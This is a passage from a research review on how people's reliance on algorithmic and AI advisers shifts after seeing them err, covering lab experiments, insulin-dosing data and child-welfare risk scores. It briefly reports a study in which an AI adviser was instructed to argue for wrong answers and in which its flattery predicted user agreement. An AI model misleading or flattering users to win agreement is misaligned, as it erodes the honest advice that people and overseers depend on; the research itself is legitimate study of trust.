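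Participants were right to turn away from this adviser. The researchers had made it wrong on purpose, and it had no good record to offset its errors. An adviser that is right 80% of the time would get four particular questions all wrong only about once in 600 tries. These participants' mistake was relying on the adviser too much. The half-right adviser was as accurate as the participants, who had been right on half of the selected questions, so neither following it nor ignoring it was a clear mistake.

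### Errors that nobody confirms

Without feedback, people did not rely less on an adviser after it gave four wrong answers. In Experiment 3, they were slightly more likely to follow the always-wrong adviser than the always-right one, though the difference could easily be chance.

On the first four questions of Experiment 2, an adviser that was always right persuaded participants 83% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 53% for one that was always wrong. Many people therefore recognized a wrong answer, yet trusted the adviser on the fifth question as much as anyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They also cite two earlier experiments in which people did learn how good an adviser was without feedback. In one, the advice was a date, which can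 be absurdly far off. In the other, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues' design removed both clues, since the questions had two possible answers and the adviser agreed with each participant exactly half the time.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied a different task without feedback and found at most a faint reaction to apparent errors. They showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI system's prediction of which was more likely, over or under, and could revise their estimate. The AI was right about 76.3% of the photographs. Participants' first estimates favored the correct answer 61.8% of the time, and their revised estimates did so 66.2% of the time. Always accepting the AI's answer would have raised their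 accuracy by about ten more percentage points. They under-relied on the AI even though nobody had told them of any errors it made.

The researchers then picked out the moments when the AI must have looked plainly wrong, because the participant had been at least 90% sure, the AI contradicted them, and they barely moved. On the next photograph, participants revised their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. This gap could reflect differences between people rather than a loss of trust after one visible error. Some people hardly ever revise, and they are likely to produce both the apparent mistake and the unrevised answer that follows. When Kovach and colleagues compared participants with their own usual behaviour, and allowed for the round and the type of recommendation, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A second measure,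 how far people moved towards the AI's answer, fell by a similarly tiny amount, but that drop was statistically significant.

People in this study often took disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. When the AI contradicted a view they held with at least 90% certainty, they moved an average of 20 to 29 percentage points towards the AI's position.

### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues expected participants to be wary at first and to trust the adviser after it had proved reliable. Instead, reliance was high from the first conversation, which mostly left little room for it to rise. In Experiment 4, with adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first question. After four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. The first-question figure is somewhat inflated because the adviser was usually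 defending a true answer. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the figure rose from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably does increase trust somewhat.

The same experiment gave some participants a human adviser, another participant whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. Everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. The effect of errors also differed:

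| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched to the AI's answer on the fifth | Switched to the human's answer on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Half right | 55% | 45% |

Two errors in four conversations lowered reliance on the AI by 35 points and reliance on the human by 6. But people trusted the AI much more to begin with, and after two errors they still followed it about as often as they followed a human with a perfect record. The larger drop therefore doesn't by itself show algorithm aversion, in which people punish a machine more than a human for the same mistakes.

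I would hesitate to treat the human column as evidence of how people judge human error. The researchers did not tell participants whether the adviser was a person or a program. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as one, while those who talked to a person were guessing which it was. The human advisers also argued badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Participants who learned that such an adviser had been right again had little reason to find the next explanation convincing.

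The AI's skill at arguing also kept some people following it after it had made errors. In Experiment 3, some participants received only a one-line hint, while others could talk to the adviser. After four confirmed errors, 6% followed the hint, compared with 21% who followed the adviser they could talk to. Of the tactics that the researchers coded in the adviser's opening messages, only flattery predicted agreement. Flattery may explain part of the difference, but it was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause.

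### One bad forecast from a good adviser

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) tested the simplest case of a good adviser making mistakes, a single severe error at the start. Participants managed flood protection for a city. In each of ten rounds, they forecast a river's water level, saw a forecast attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, revised their own, and learned the true level. The advice was identical whichever source it came from. Participants lost money for every centimetre of error. Following the first piece of advice cost 30% of the starting budget, but the other nine were good.

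The 87 participants whose data the researchers kept did not reduce their reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert after the bad forecast. Between the second round and the tenth, their weight of advice rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert, whose advice had an average weight of 0.36.

The experiment was small, and both results are uncertain. The 95% interval around the first estimate runs from roughly −0.27 to +0.28, so it doesn't rule out an immediate drop about as large as the later gain. The evidence for that gain is also thin, since it was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations. The screen also displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods alongside every forecast, so participants could see that the severe failure was unusual. An overseer who remembers only the last few answers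 would lack that information.

A second experiment in *Algorithmic Advice-Taking Beyond MAE* (Leffrang and Mueller, 2024) tested whether one large miss affects reliance differently from many small ones. The 115 participants estimated the market values of football players with help from an algorithm. For some, the algorithm made one very bad prediction, and for others it made repeated smaller errors with the same average error. Participants took more advice from the algorithm with the large miss, although the researchers had expected that miss to be more memorable and do more harm.

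The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose two algorithms each make ten predictions with an average error of 10. The first misses by 10 every time, while the second misses by 5 nine times and by 55 once. Someone who judges an adviser by how often it is close, and disregards the one large error, will prefer the second. If people count bad answers this way, a run of modest errors could reduce reliance on a good adviser more than a single very large one. However, Leffrang and Mueller did not test runs, and their algorithm gave numerical predictions, which have no sharp line between right and wrong.

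### Eighteen days and forty rounds

In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (2022), Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres followed 401 people who made financial predictions outside the laboratory over 18 days, with advice from a human or an algorithm. Throughout the study, people used inaccurate advice less when it came from the algorithm. This gap grew logarithmically, quickly at first and then hardly at all. On such a curve, half of the change over 18 days happens by about day four. Chacón Hiriart and colleagues conclude that first impressions are crucial and that inaccurate algorithms acquire a bad reputation more easily than equally inaccurate humans.

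This supports the idea that people penalize machines more harshly than humans, with evidence from a realistic period of time. But the advisers people turned away from were inaccurate, so relying on them less may have been sensible. That doesn't explain why people were more lenient with the human.

The levelling-off may also depend on who is using the algorithm. In *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* (2025), the same team repeated the exercise over nine days with 427 people who predicted exchange rates or temperatures. Engineers kept reducing their use of the inaccurate algorithm. Leffrang also found, in a programming task with 542 people, that those who knew more about AI took less of its advice, especially when the advice was bad. Technical knowledge seems to make people quicker to drop a poor adviser. It could also make them quicker to drop a good one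 after a run of errors, but neither study examined this.

Experience can instead increase people's reliance on an algorithm when it performs better than they do and they can see that it does. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, asked 143 students to forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. In every round, students could make the forecast themselves or leave it to an algorithm, and they earned 50 cents for each correct forecast. The researchers told them that the algorithm was right 70% of the time. The price history contained no usable pattern, so intuition would be right about half the time.

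| Rounds | Forecasts that students handed to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| 36–40 | 51% |

By the end, students had watched the algorithm make about a dozen mistakes and were using it twice as often as at the start. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues had also seen both forecasters perform, but they then made only one choice. The students could choose again every round. After each round, the screen showed what they had earned and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm, which made their own errors as hard to overlook as the algorithm's.

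Even so, students' use of the algorithm hardly rose after round 20, and in the last five rounds they still rejected it about half the time, which cost them money. From the first five rounds to the last five, 79 students increased their use and 17 reduced it. Filiz and colleagues conclude that overconfidence explains part of the initial reluctance, and that something else keeps people from using the algorithm after they have learned how poor their own forecasts are.

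The stock-market students also started from much lower reliance than the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Students who handed over a forecast gave up the decision, whereas a person who has talked with a language model still makes the final choice and may feel that the conclusion is their own. The students also received forecasts without any supporting argument.

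### Confident errors and recovery

Almost all of these experiments leave out stated confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It used a betting game to measure trust. Participants saw an AI system's answer and stated confidence, then bet on whether the answer was right. A few confidently wrong answers damaged trust, which recovered slowly.

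The game also compared confident errors with correct answers given with low confidence. Users may skip a bet they should have made when a correct answer comes with low confidence, or make one they should have skipped when an error comes with high confidence. The two faults are equivalent in payoff, but Dhuliawala and colleagues found that users forgave the low-confidence correct answers more readily. They also found that a user can judge the system differently on different types of question, which suggests that a run of errors on one type need not damage the adviser's credibility on the others.

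A well-calibrated adviser makes few errors at high confidence, and its runs of errors should fall mostly on cases where it expressed low confidence, which may limit the loss of trust. But it will still be wrong on one in twenty of the claims it makes with 95% confidence, and the user cannot tell from one such error whether the stated confidence has become unreliable. In the betting game, the system was miscalibrated during the bad period, so some loss of trust was justified. The slow recovery of trust is easier to criticise, although a user who has seen the confidence figures fail has good reason to want more than a few correct answers before betting on them again.

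Better performance often fails to restore trust fully, and it can only help if people can see it. Without outcome feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not tell a perfect adviser from a very poor one, so they would have been unlikely to notice an improvement.

A developer can instead apologise or explain. An apology alone gives the overseer no new information about the next answer. An explanation can be informative if it identifies the cause and the cases affected. For example, if the overseer learns that a data feed failed on Monday and has worked since Tuesday, they have a reason to discount Monday's errors and monitor that feed. But the overseer has to believe the explanation, and people are poor at telling why an AI adviser went wrong. In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser was following instructions to mislead participants, yet they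 rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally plausible, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

### Whether the order of the errors matters

Early errors seem to reduce reliance the most in Chacón Hiriart and colleagues' data, while participants in the flood experiment quickly forgave an error in the first round. The displayed record may explain the difference. A strong reaction to one early mistake is reasonable when someone knows nothing else about the adviser, because the mistake is most of the evidence they have, but it is a small part of the evidence for someone who can see 34 earlier periods. An early mistake should not keep its extra weight after many more answers have come in, unless the adviser has changed.

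Late errors matter for a different reason, since they may be the first sign of a fault. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that both the timing and the severity of an AI system's mistakes affected people's willingness to rely on it (*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*). They link their work to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight.

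None of these studies isolated the effect of a run by showing one group the errors together and another group the same errors spread out. Jones and colleagues varied the number of errors, so their always-wrong adviser differs from the others in accuracy as well as in having a run. Leffrang and colleagues used only one error. Filiz and colleagues used four price sequences. An algorithm that is right 70% of the time has a 54% chance of making three errors in a row within 40 rounds, so at least one of the sequences very probably contained such a run, but they did not examine what the students did after it.

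The order of an adviser's errors should affect how much an overseer relies on it. The adviser in the earlier examples is right 80% of the time when sound and 40% when broken. Suppose it also has a 1% chance of breaking before each case, and after a long good spell it gives seven more answers, four of them wrong. If the four errors come last, the overseer should expect the next answer to be right 53% of the time. This rises to 67% if errors and correct answers alternate, starting and ending with an error, and to 71% if the four errors come first. An overseer whose alternative is right 65% of the time should therefore switch only if the four errors come last. An experiment using these three orders could distinguish a justified reaction to a run of errors from an excessive one.

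Jones and colleagues' published data may already allow a small part of that comparison. Their half-right adviser made two errors in its first four conversations. If the order was random, about half the participants saw the errors back to back and half saw them apart. The two experiments that combined this adviser with a language model and feedback would then provide about 60 people per group, enough to detect a large effect of a very short run.

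## Why some machine errors cost more trust than others

Two advisers can make the same number of errors in the same order and still lose different amounts of trust. Some explanations concern features of the mistake, such as how easy it was to spot or how far the advice was from a perfect answer, and should apply equally to human advisers. Others concern beliefs about machines, such as the belief that software can't learn from its mistakes. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of explanation by having a person make the same error and checking whether trust falls as far.

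### Errors that anyone can recognise

Blatant mistakes are those that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on them in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*. In Experiment 1, people avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, though less so when the researchers had boosted participants' expertise. Perhaps people who know the subject can also recognise an algorithm's good answers and weigh them against its mistakes.

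Experiments 2 and 4 compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Blatant mistakes made people more reluctant to use a predictive model in a numerical estimation task and a language model in a reasoning task. Participants in both experiments avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. Experiment 3 directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and blatant mistakes seem to have contributed to the aversion there too. Some of what researchers have called algorithm aversion may therefore be a dislike of obviously bad advice from anyone.

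That dislike can be reasonable when nobody tells the overseer the true answers. The adviser in the earlier examples is right 80% of the time when sound and 40% when broken. If the overseer can tell right answers from wrong ones 95% of the time, each answer that looks wrong multiplies the odds that the adviser is broken by about 2.6. If the overseer can tell only 60% of the time, the factor is about 1.2, because most of the answers that look wrong from a sound adviser are correct. Four suspicious answers in a row multiply the odds by about 43 at 95% accuracy, but only by about 2 at 60%. This fits how Jones and colleagues' participants behaved. They rejected many wrong answers without feedback but did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

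A blatant error might also be evidence about an adviser's other answers. A person who fails at easy sums will probably fail at hard ones, so a wrong answer to an easy question is a reason to doubt the rest. This inference is less safe for AI systems, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people still make this inference about AI. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

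Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors fell on easy tasks and 25 cents when they fell on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

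Participants in this experiment could see failures on both hard and easy tasks. Together with the results of Müller-Trede and colleagues, this suggests that blatant errors reduce trust mainly because people notice them. But the evidence is mixed, since easy-task errors lowered participants' general expectations of AI significantly more than hard-task errors did. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people gave lower estimates of accuracy after errors on easy tasks.

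Bids also fell surprisingly little as the number of errors rose. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, and ten attempts are not much evidence. Still, this is far from wholesale abandonment, even though the errors came in a block. The tasks ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so a participant's five errors came either at the start or at the end. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, which could show whether bids were lower when the block came last.

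### A preference for forecasts that are sometimes perfect

When the advice is a number, each additional unit of error matters less to people as the error grows. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found this diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error in nine studies with 4,820 participants.

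A simple formula for this preference comes from Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*:

penalty = e^α

Here e is the size of the error and α measures the person's sensitivity to additional error. If α is 1, each unit of error matters equally. If α is between 0 and 1, each further unit matters less than the one before, and as α approaches 0 the person cares only whether the forecast was exactly right. Many statistical models minimise squared error, which corresponds to an α of 2 and penalises large errors heavily.

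Suppose one forecaster always misses by 4, while another is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half.

| | Steady forecaster | Erratic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (α = 1) | 4 | 5 |
| Average squared error (α = 2) | 16 | 50 |
| Average penalty if α = ½ | 2 | 1.58 |

The steady forecaster is more accurate by both of the usual measures, but anyone whose α is below about 0.76 prefers the erratic one. A person with an α of ½ would become indifferent only when the erratic forecaster's bad misses reached 16. Its average error would then be 8, twice the steady forecaster's.

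People seem to value a forecaster's chance of being perfect as well as its average performance. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment in which participants paid more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, Dietvorst and Bharti varied how predictable the outcomes were and let people choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the outcomes became less predictable, more people chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

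Dietvorst's 16 later studies suggest that this is a settled preference about forecasts rather than confusion. In one, 250 people saw how many of the five petals were spotted on each of 35 flowers, then predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. About 68% of participants predicted within half a petal of 5. A guess of 5 has the best chance of being exactly right but a larger error on average. In two similar studies, people who scored higher on a short test of number skills were more likely to predict the most common value.

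This preference can make a good forecaster seem to make many errors in a row. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the MBA model came within 5 percentiles of the truth 18% of the time. If anything further off counts as wrong, the model would be wrong about five given students in a row 37% of the time, compared with 47% for the participants' own forecasts. When outcomes are that uncertain, a run of misses is little evidence of how good either forecaster is.

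Diminishing sensitivity alone doesn't explain the 2015 results. The model also produced more near-perfect forecasts than the participants did, and even people who recognised that it was more likely to make a perfect forecast were less likely to choose it after seeing it perform.

The preference for erratic forecasters over steadier ones applies to people as well as machines, but it usually counts against the algorithm because the algorithm is usually steadier. It has no effect on yes-or-no questions, where all errors are the same size. Whether it leads to bad decisions depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one. Someone entering a contest to guess the exact number of sweets in a jar should choose the erratic forecaster, while a manager ordering stock will usually lose money by doing so.

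### Forgiving whichever option is usual

People may also judge an algorithm's error harshly because using an algorithm is the unusual choice. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler tested this in two studies with 1,199 participants, reported in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025). In a story about college admissions, either a human officer or an algorithm had to search 100 past applications for 30 students who would fail to graduate, and missed 16 of them. In a story about a factory, a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers.

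The researchers also varied whether humans or algorithms were the conventional option. They told participants that the conventional option had done the job for ten years, was the choice of 85% of the industry, and was essential to the system. Participants then recommended one or the other for the future. The table shows how many recommended the option that had just erred.

| Conventional option | Option that erred | Admissions | Speaker testing |
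|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 55% | 48% |
| Human | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Human | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

When humans were the conventional choice, participants were far more forgiving of a human who erred than of an algorithm that did. When algorithms were the conventional choice, participants were about equally forgiving of both in the admissions story and more forgiving of the algorithm in the factory story. Tariq and colleagues conclude that part of algorithm aversion is a more general aversion to whichever option is not the convention.

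The comparison within each row of conditions, though, sets a conventional option against an unconventional one as well as a human against an algorithm. It is fairer to compare a human and an algorithm in the same position. The algorithm did worse even when it was the conventional choice. After an error, a conventional human kept 55% support in the admissions story, compared with 19% for a conventional algorithm. In the factory story, the figures were 48% and 31%. Participants also rated an algorithm's errors as more serious and concerning than a human's even when algorithms were the convention, although the gap in the admissions story shrank from 0.78 points to 0.31 on a six-point scale.

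The framing may also have given participants good reasons for their choices. Ten years of use and wide adoption are some evidence that a method works, and replacing something essential is expensive. An overseer who keeps an established adviser after a bad test but drops a new one after the same result may be using sound prior information. Because the researchers changed all three features together, their results don't show whether people responded to that information or to what was normal. Participants were also judging stories, with no money at stake.

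A related habit may affect people deciding about their own work. In another article on Dietvorst's research, Chicago Booth explains that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets a performance target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. In one study, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. If no forecaster can reach the target, a run of misses counts only against the algorithm, because people don't hold human judgement to the same target.

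### Whether people expect machines to be perfect

A common explanation for the remaining harshness is that people expect humans to make mistakes and machines to be perfect, so a machine's error violates their expectations more. If so, telling people that an algorithm is only as good as a human should soften their reaction to its errors.

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, included this test in an experiment with a final sample of 709 people. Participants read about a man who lost a job opportunity or a mortgage because a human or an algorithm made a mistake. Some of those who read about the algorithm also learned that it performed as well as humans, or better.

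People had harsher gut reactions to the algorithm's error. They found it less acceptable, felt more negative about it, and were more inclined to take action. But they blamed the algorithm less and held it less accountable. These differences did not depend on how well they understood the algorithm to perform, how serious the consequences were, or whether the decision concerned a job or a loan. The result gives little support to the idea that people react more harshly because they expect algorithms to be perfect, although a one-line statement about performance may be too weak to change that expectation.

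People can reject an algorithm even when they assign it little blame for its mistakes. They may blame a person for a mistake and later forgive them, but respond to an algorithm's mistake by replacing it. Researchers who measure only anger or blame would therefore miss some of the reaction.

### The belief that machines don't learn

The 2015 participants believed that a model learns less from its mistakes than a person does, which could also explain why people treat the same error differently when a model makes it. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) found that people avoid algorithms partly because of this belief, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn reduces the avoidance.

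In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) let some participants see an adviser's estimates improve. The 452 participants played call-centre managers and estimated how many calls would arrive on a given day. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate for a bonus, with advice from either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software". Some participants practised alone, so they had not seen the adviser perform. Others saw the adviser's estimate and the true number of calls in every practice round. For some of them, the adviser's error stayed roughly constant, averaging 5.5%. For others, it fell from 12% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth. The table gives the average weight participants placed on the advice in their final estimate.

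| What participants had seen | Human expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier advice | 58% | 75% |
| An adviser that did not improve | 64% | 40% |
| An adviser that improved | 55% | 64% |

People who had watched the software err without improving gave it much less weight than people who had not seen it perform. Among those who saw it improve, most of this loss disappeared. Both differences were statistically significant, but the gap between the human and the software that did not improve was only marginally significant.

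These participants were right to give the improving software more weight. Its average error over the eight rounds was larger, at 6.3%, but its latest estimates were the best guide to its next one. Someone who noticed the trend would expect an error of about 4.5% from it and about 5.5% from the software that did not improve.

The weights participants gave to advisers that did not improve are harder to justify. In a pretest, people making similar estimates had an average error of 5.5%, the same as those advisers. When two unbiased estimates are equally accurate, it is best to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 50%. Participants gave the software's advice a weight of 40% and the human's 64%. Improvement made no clear difference to how much they relied on the human, perhaps because they assumed that an experienced person learns.

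A label can have a similar effect without any demonstration. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants made decisions about finance or healthcare for real rewards. Participants used algorithms more when the algorithms were labelled as learning. Above a certain level of accuracy, further improvements also increased use more for labelled algorithms than for unlabelled ones.

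The label "learning" is useful only if it is true of the system it describes. Berger and colleagues point out that developers train some systems only before release, while others continue to learn in use. Calling a system of the first type "learning" would make people rely on it more without improving its next answer. But if a system does keep changing, its old record is a weaker guide to its present accuracy, so its overseer has more reason to take a run of errors seriously.

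### Distrusting other AI systems after one fails

An error can also reduce trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, ran four experiments in different settings and found that people generalised more widely from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error. They attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors.

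People appear to generalise similarly across the abilities of a single system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) compares people's expectations of themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Someone who thinks this way may stop asking an AI system about tax law after it fails at geography. By contrast, users in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game distinguished between types of question.

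How far an overseer should generalise from one AI adviser's errors to another adviser depends on what the systems share. Suppose four errors in a row have raised the chance that the first adviser is broken to 45%, as in the earlier example, so a human who is right 65% of the time is now the better choice. Suppose also that a second AI adviser has the same accuracy as the first in each state, sound or broken. If half of all faults affect both systems, perhaps because they use the same underlying model, the second has about a 23% chance of being broken and an expected accuracy of 71%. The overseer should stop using the first adviser but prefer the second to the human. Dropping both would make sense only if nearly all faults were shared.

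### Whether an error feels like a betrayal

People sometimes avoid a risk more when another person could cause the loss by breaking their trust. Economists call this betrayal aversion. If it were stronger towards machines, it could help explain why people punish an algorithm's errors, but the best evidence suggests it is weaker.

*Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental financial market in which human and algorithmic advisers posed the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the human expert, but no less willing to delegate to the algorithm. Participants lost 20% of their subsequent earnings by avoiding the human expert. An earlier version of the research, in Kormylo's *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), found that betrayal aversion reduced use of the human expert by 16%, again with no effect on use of the algorithm. Betrayal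 aversion may therefore help explain why some people favour algorithms before seeing them err.

The result may not carry over to assistants that people talk to every day. A research summary published by Newswise describes three studies of voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, with which users can form something like a relationship. When people felt that their assistant had betrayed them, they felt less close to it and were less inclined to buy products it later recommended. The studies show that people can feel betrayed by software, but they don't suggest that people punish machines more, because the summary mentions no comparison with a human assistant.

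Users who suspect a conversational adviser of misleading them, as many of Jones and colleagues' participants did, may mistake a run of ordinary errors for a breach of trust, even if the adviser is well calibrated and its uncertain answers are marked as such.

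## Patients, professionals and regulators who have seen an automated adviser fail

Participants in most of the experiments so far had never used the adviser and had little at stake. People who use automated advice at work or for their health often know the system well and bear the consequences of its mistakes. To judge how they respond, we need to know whether they saw a run of errors, whether their alternative was worse than the adviser, and whether they limited their response to the part of the system that failed.

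### Insulin doses

Lin, Kim and Tong (2026), in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, analysed 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm or their own judgement. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the rise in their use of it after they made a mistake themselves. The 2015 experiments had suggested the opposite, that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm that errs than in themselves.

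Dosing errors are easy to notice, because patients can measure their blood sugar afterwards, but it is harder to say who caused them. Many insulin pumps include a bolus calculator, which recommends a dose for a meal with a formula like this:

dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (blood sugar − target) / correction factor − insulin still active

Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each extra unit lowers their blood sugar by 30 mg/dL. They are about to eat 60 grams, their blood sugar is 180, their target is 120, and they have no insulin still active. The calculator recommends 6 + 2 = 8 units. If the meal actually contains 90 grams, the dose is 3 units too small and their blood sugar ends up about 90 mg/dL above target. The patient followed the algorithm but got a bad result because they underestimated the carbohydrate in the meal. Buchanan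 and Zabinsky's *Comparison of Insulin Pump Bolus Calculators Reveals Wide Variation in Dose Recommendations* lists the accuracy of carbohydrate counting, exercise and the composition of the meal among the factors these calculators leave out. A patient who knows this has good reason not to blame the calculator for some of the bad results.

Patients also seem to do better when they use bolus calculators consistently. Buchanan and Zabinsky cite several studies in which consistent users had lower average blood sugar and fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. These patients may also be more careful in other ways, so the calculators may not account for all of the difference.

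Lin and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment to find out why their result differed from the earlier ones, and reproduced both patterns. Feedback made people more likely to choose the human when they made a single decision, as in the 2015 studies, and more likely to choose the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. Lin and colleagues conclude that seeing errors is not the fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may even increase use of an algorithm over time. One possible reason is that people who decide repeatedly can try the algorithm once after a bad decision and go back if it does no better.

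Even people who react less to the algorithm's mistakes than to their own may not always use the algorithm. Suppose each mistake by the algorithm lowers a patient's chance of using it next time by 2 percentage points, each mistake of their own raises it by 3, and nothing else matters. If both err equally often, use settles at about 60%. Above that level, the patient sees more of the algorithm's mistakes and fewer of their own, so use falls again. If the algorithm errs half as often as the patient, use settles at about 75%, which means the patient keeps rejecting the better adviser on about a quarter of doses.

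The insulin study is strong evidence against the idea that people generally punish an algorithm's mistakes more than their own. It is weaker evidence about runs of errors, because it measures the response to a mistake without comparing consecutive mistakes with scattered ones. Patients who permanently gave up on the algorithm may also contribute few decisions to data like these, which would make patients overall look more forgiving than they are.

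### Child-welfare screeners who received faulty scores

Screeners at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to pass on for investigation. Software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score for each report, but a glitch caused it to display some miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the glitch to find out whether screeners could tell when the tool was wrong. Screeners' decisions had changed once they had the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

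The screeners changed their behaviour in response to the tool, so their overrides suggest that they combined its scores with other information and gave the scores less weight when the two conflicted. The overrides alone would not show this. Screeners who ignored the tool completely would also disagree with wrong scores more often than with correct ones, because wrong scores fit the facts of the case less well. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato and colleagues call the screeners' overrides "corrective overrides".

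The screeners could reject a suspicious score without giving up the tool, which is close to the best response an overseer can make to a partial fault. They had information that the tool lacked, such as what the caller had told them. But De-Arteaga and colleagues compared reports one at a time, so their result doesn't show whether screeners who had just seen several faulty scores also became less willing to follow the correct ones that came next. The glitch may have produced such runs, so the county's records might answer that question.

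*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which studied the same tool, found that senior screeners referred more reports for investigation than junior ones, even when the reports had the same characteristics and scores. The difference persisted over time. An overseer may therefore disagree with an algorithm because of a stable view of how much risk to accept, rather than in reaction to its errors.

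In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. Disregarding a middling score makes sense if it only confirms that a family is typical, but it is a mistake if the caseworkers were about to treat the family as unusually dangerous or safe, because the score is then evidence against their view. An algorithm's reputation will also depend largely on its extreme scores, since those are the ones people discuss.

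### Managers and drivers who override recommendations

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a system's demand forecasts. Overrides helped with newer products that were still growing and hurt with products in decline. This is probably because merchants know more than the system about a product with a short sales history, but have less to add once the system has years of data.

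The retailer would therefore do better to limit overrides to newer products than to ban them or allow them everywhere. A merchant who sees three bad forecasts for new products has learned that the system is weak on such products, which was predictable. If the merchant then overrides forecasts for old products too, the retailer loses money.

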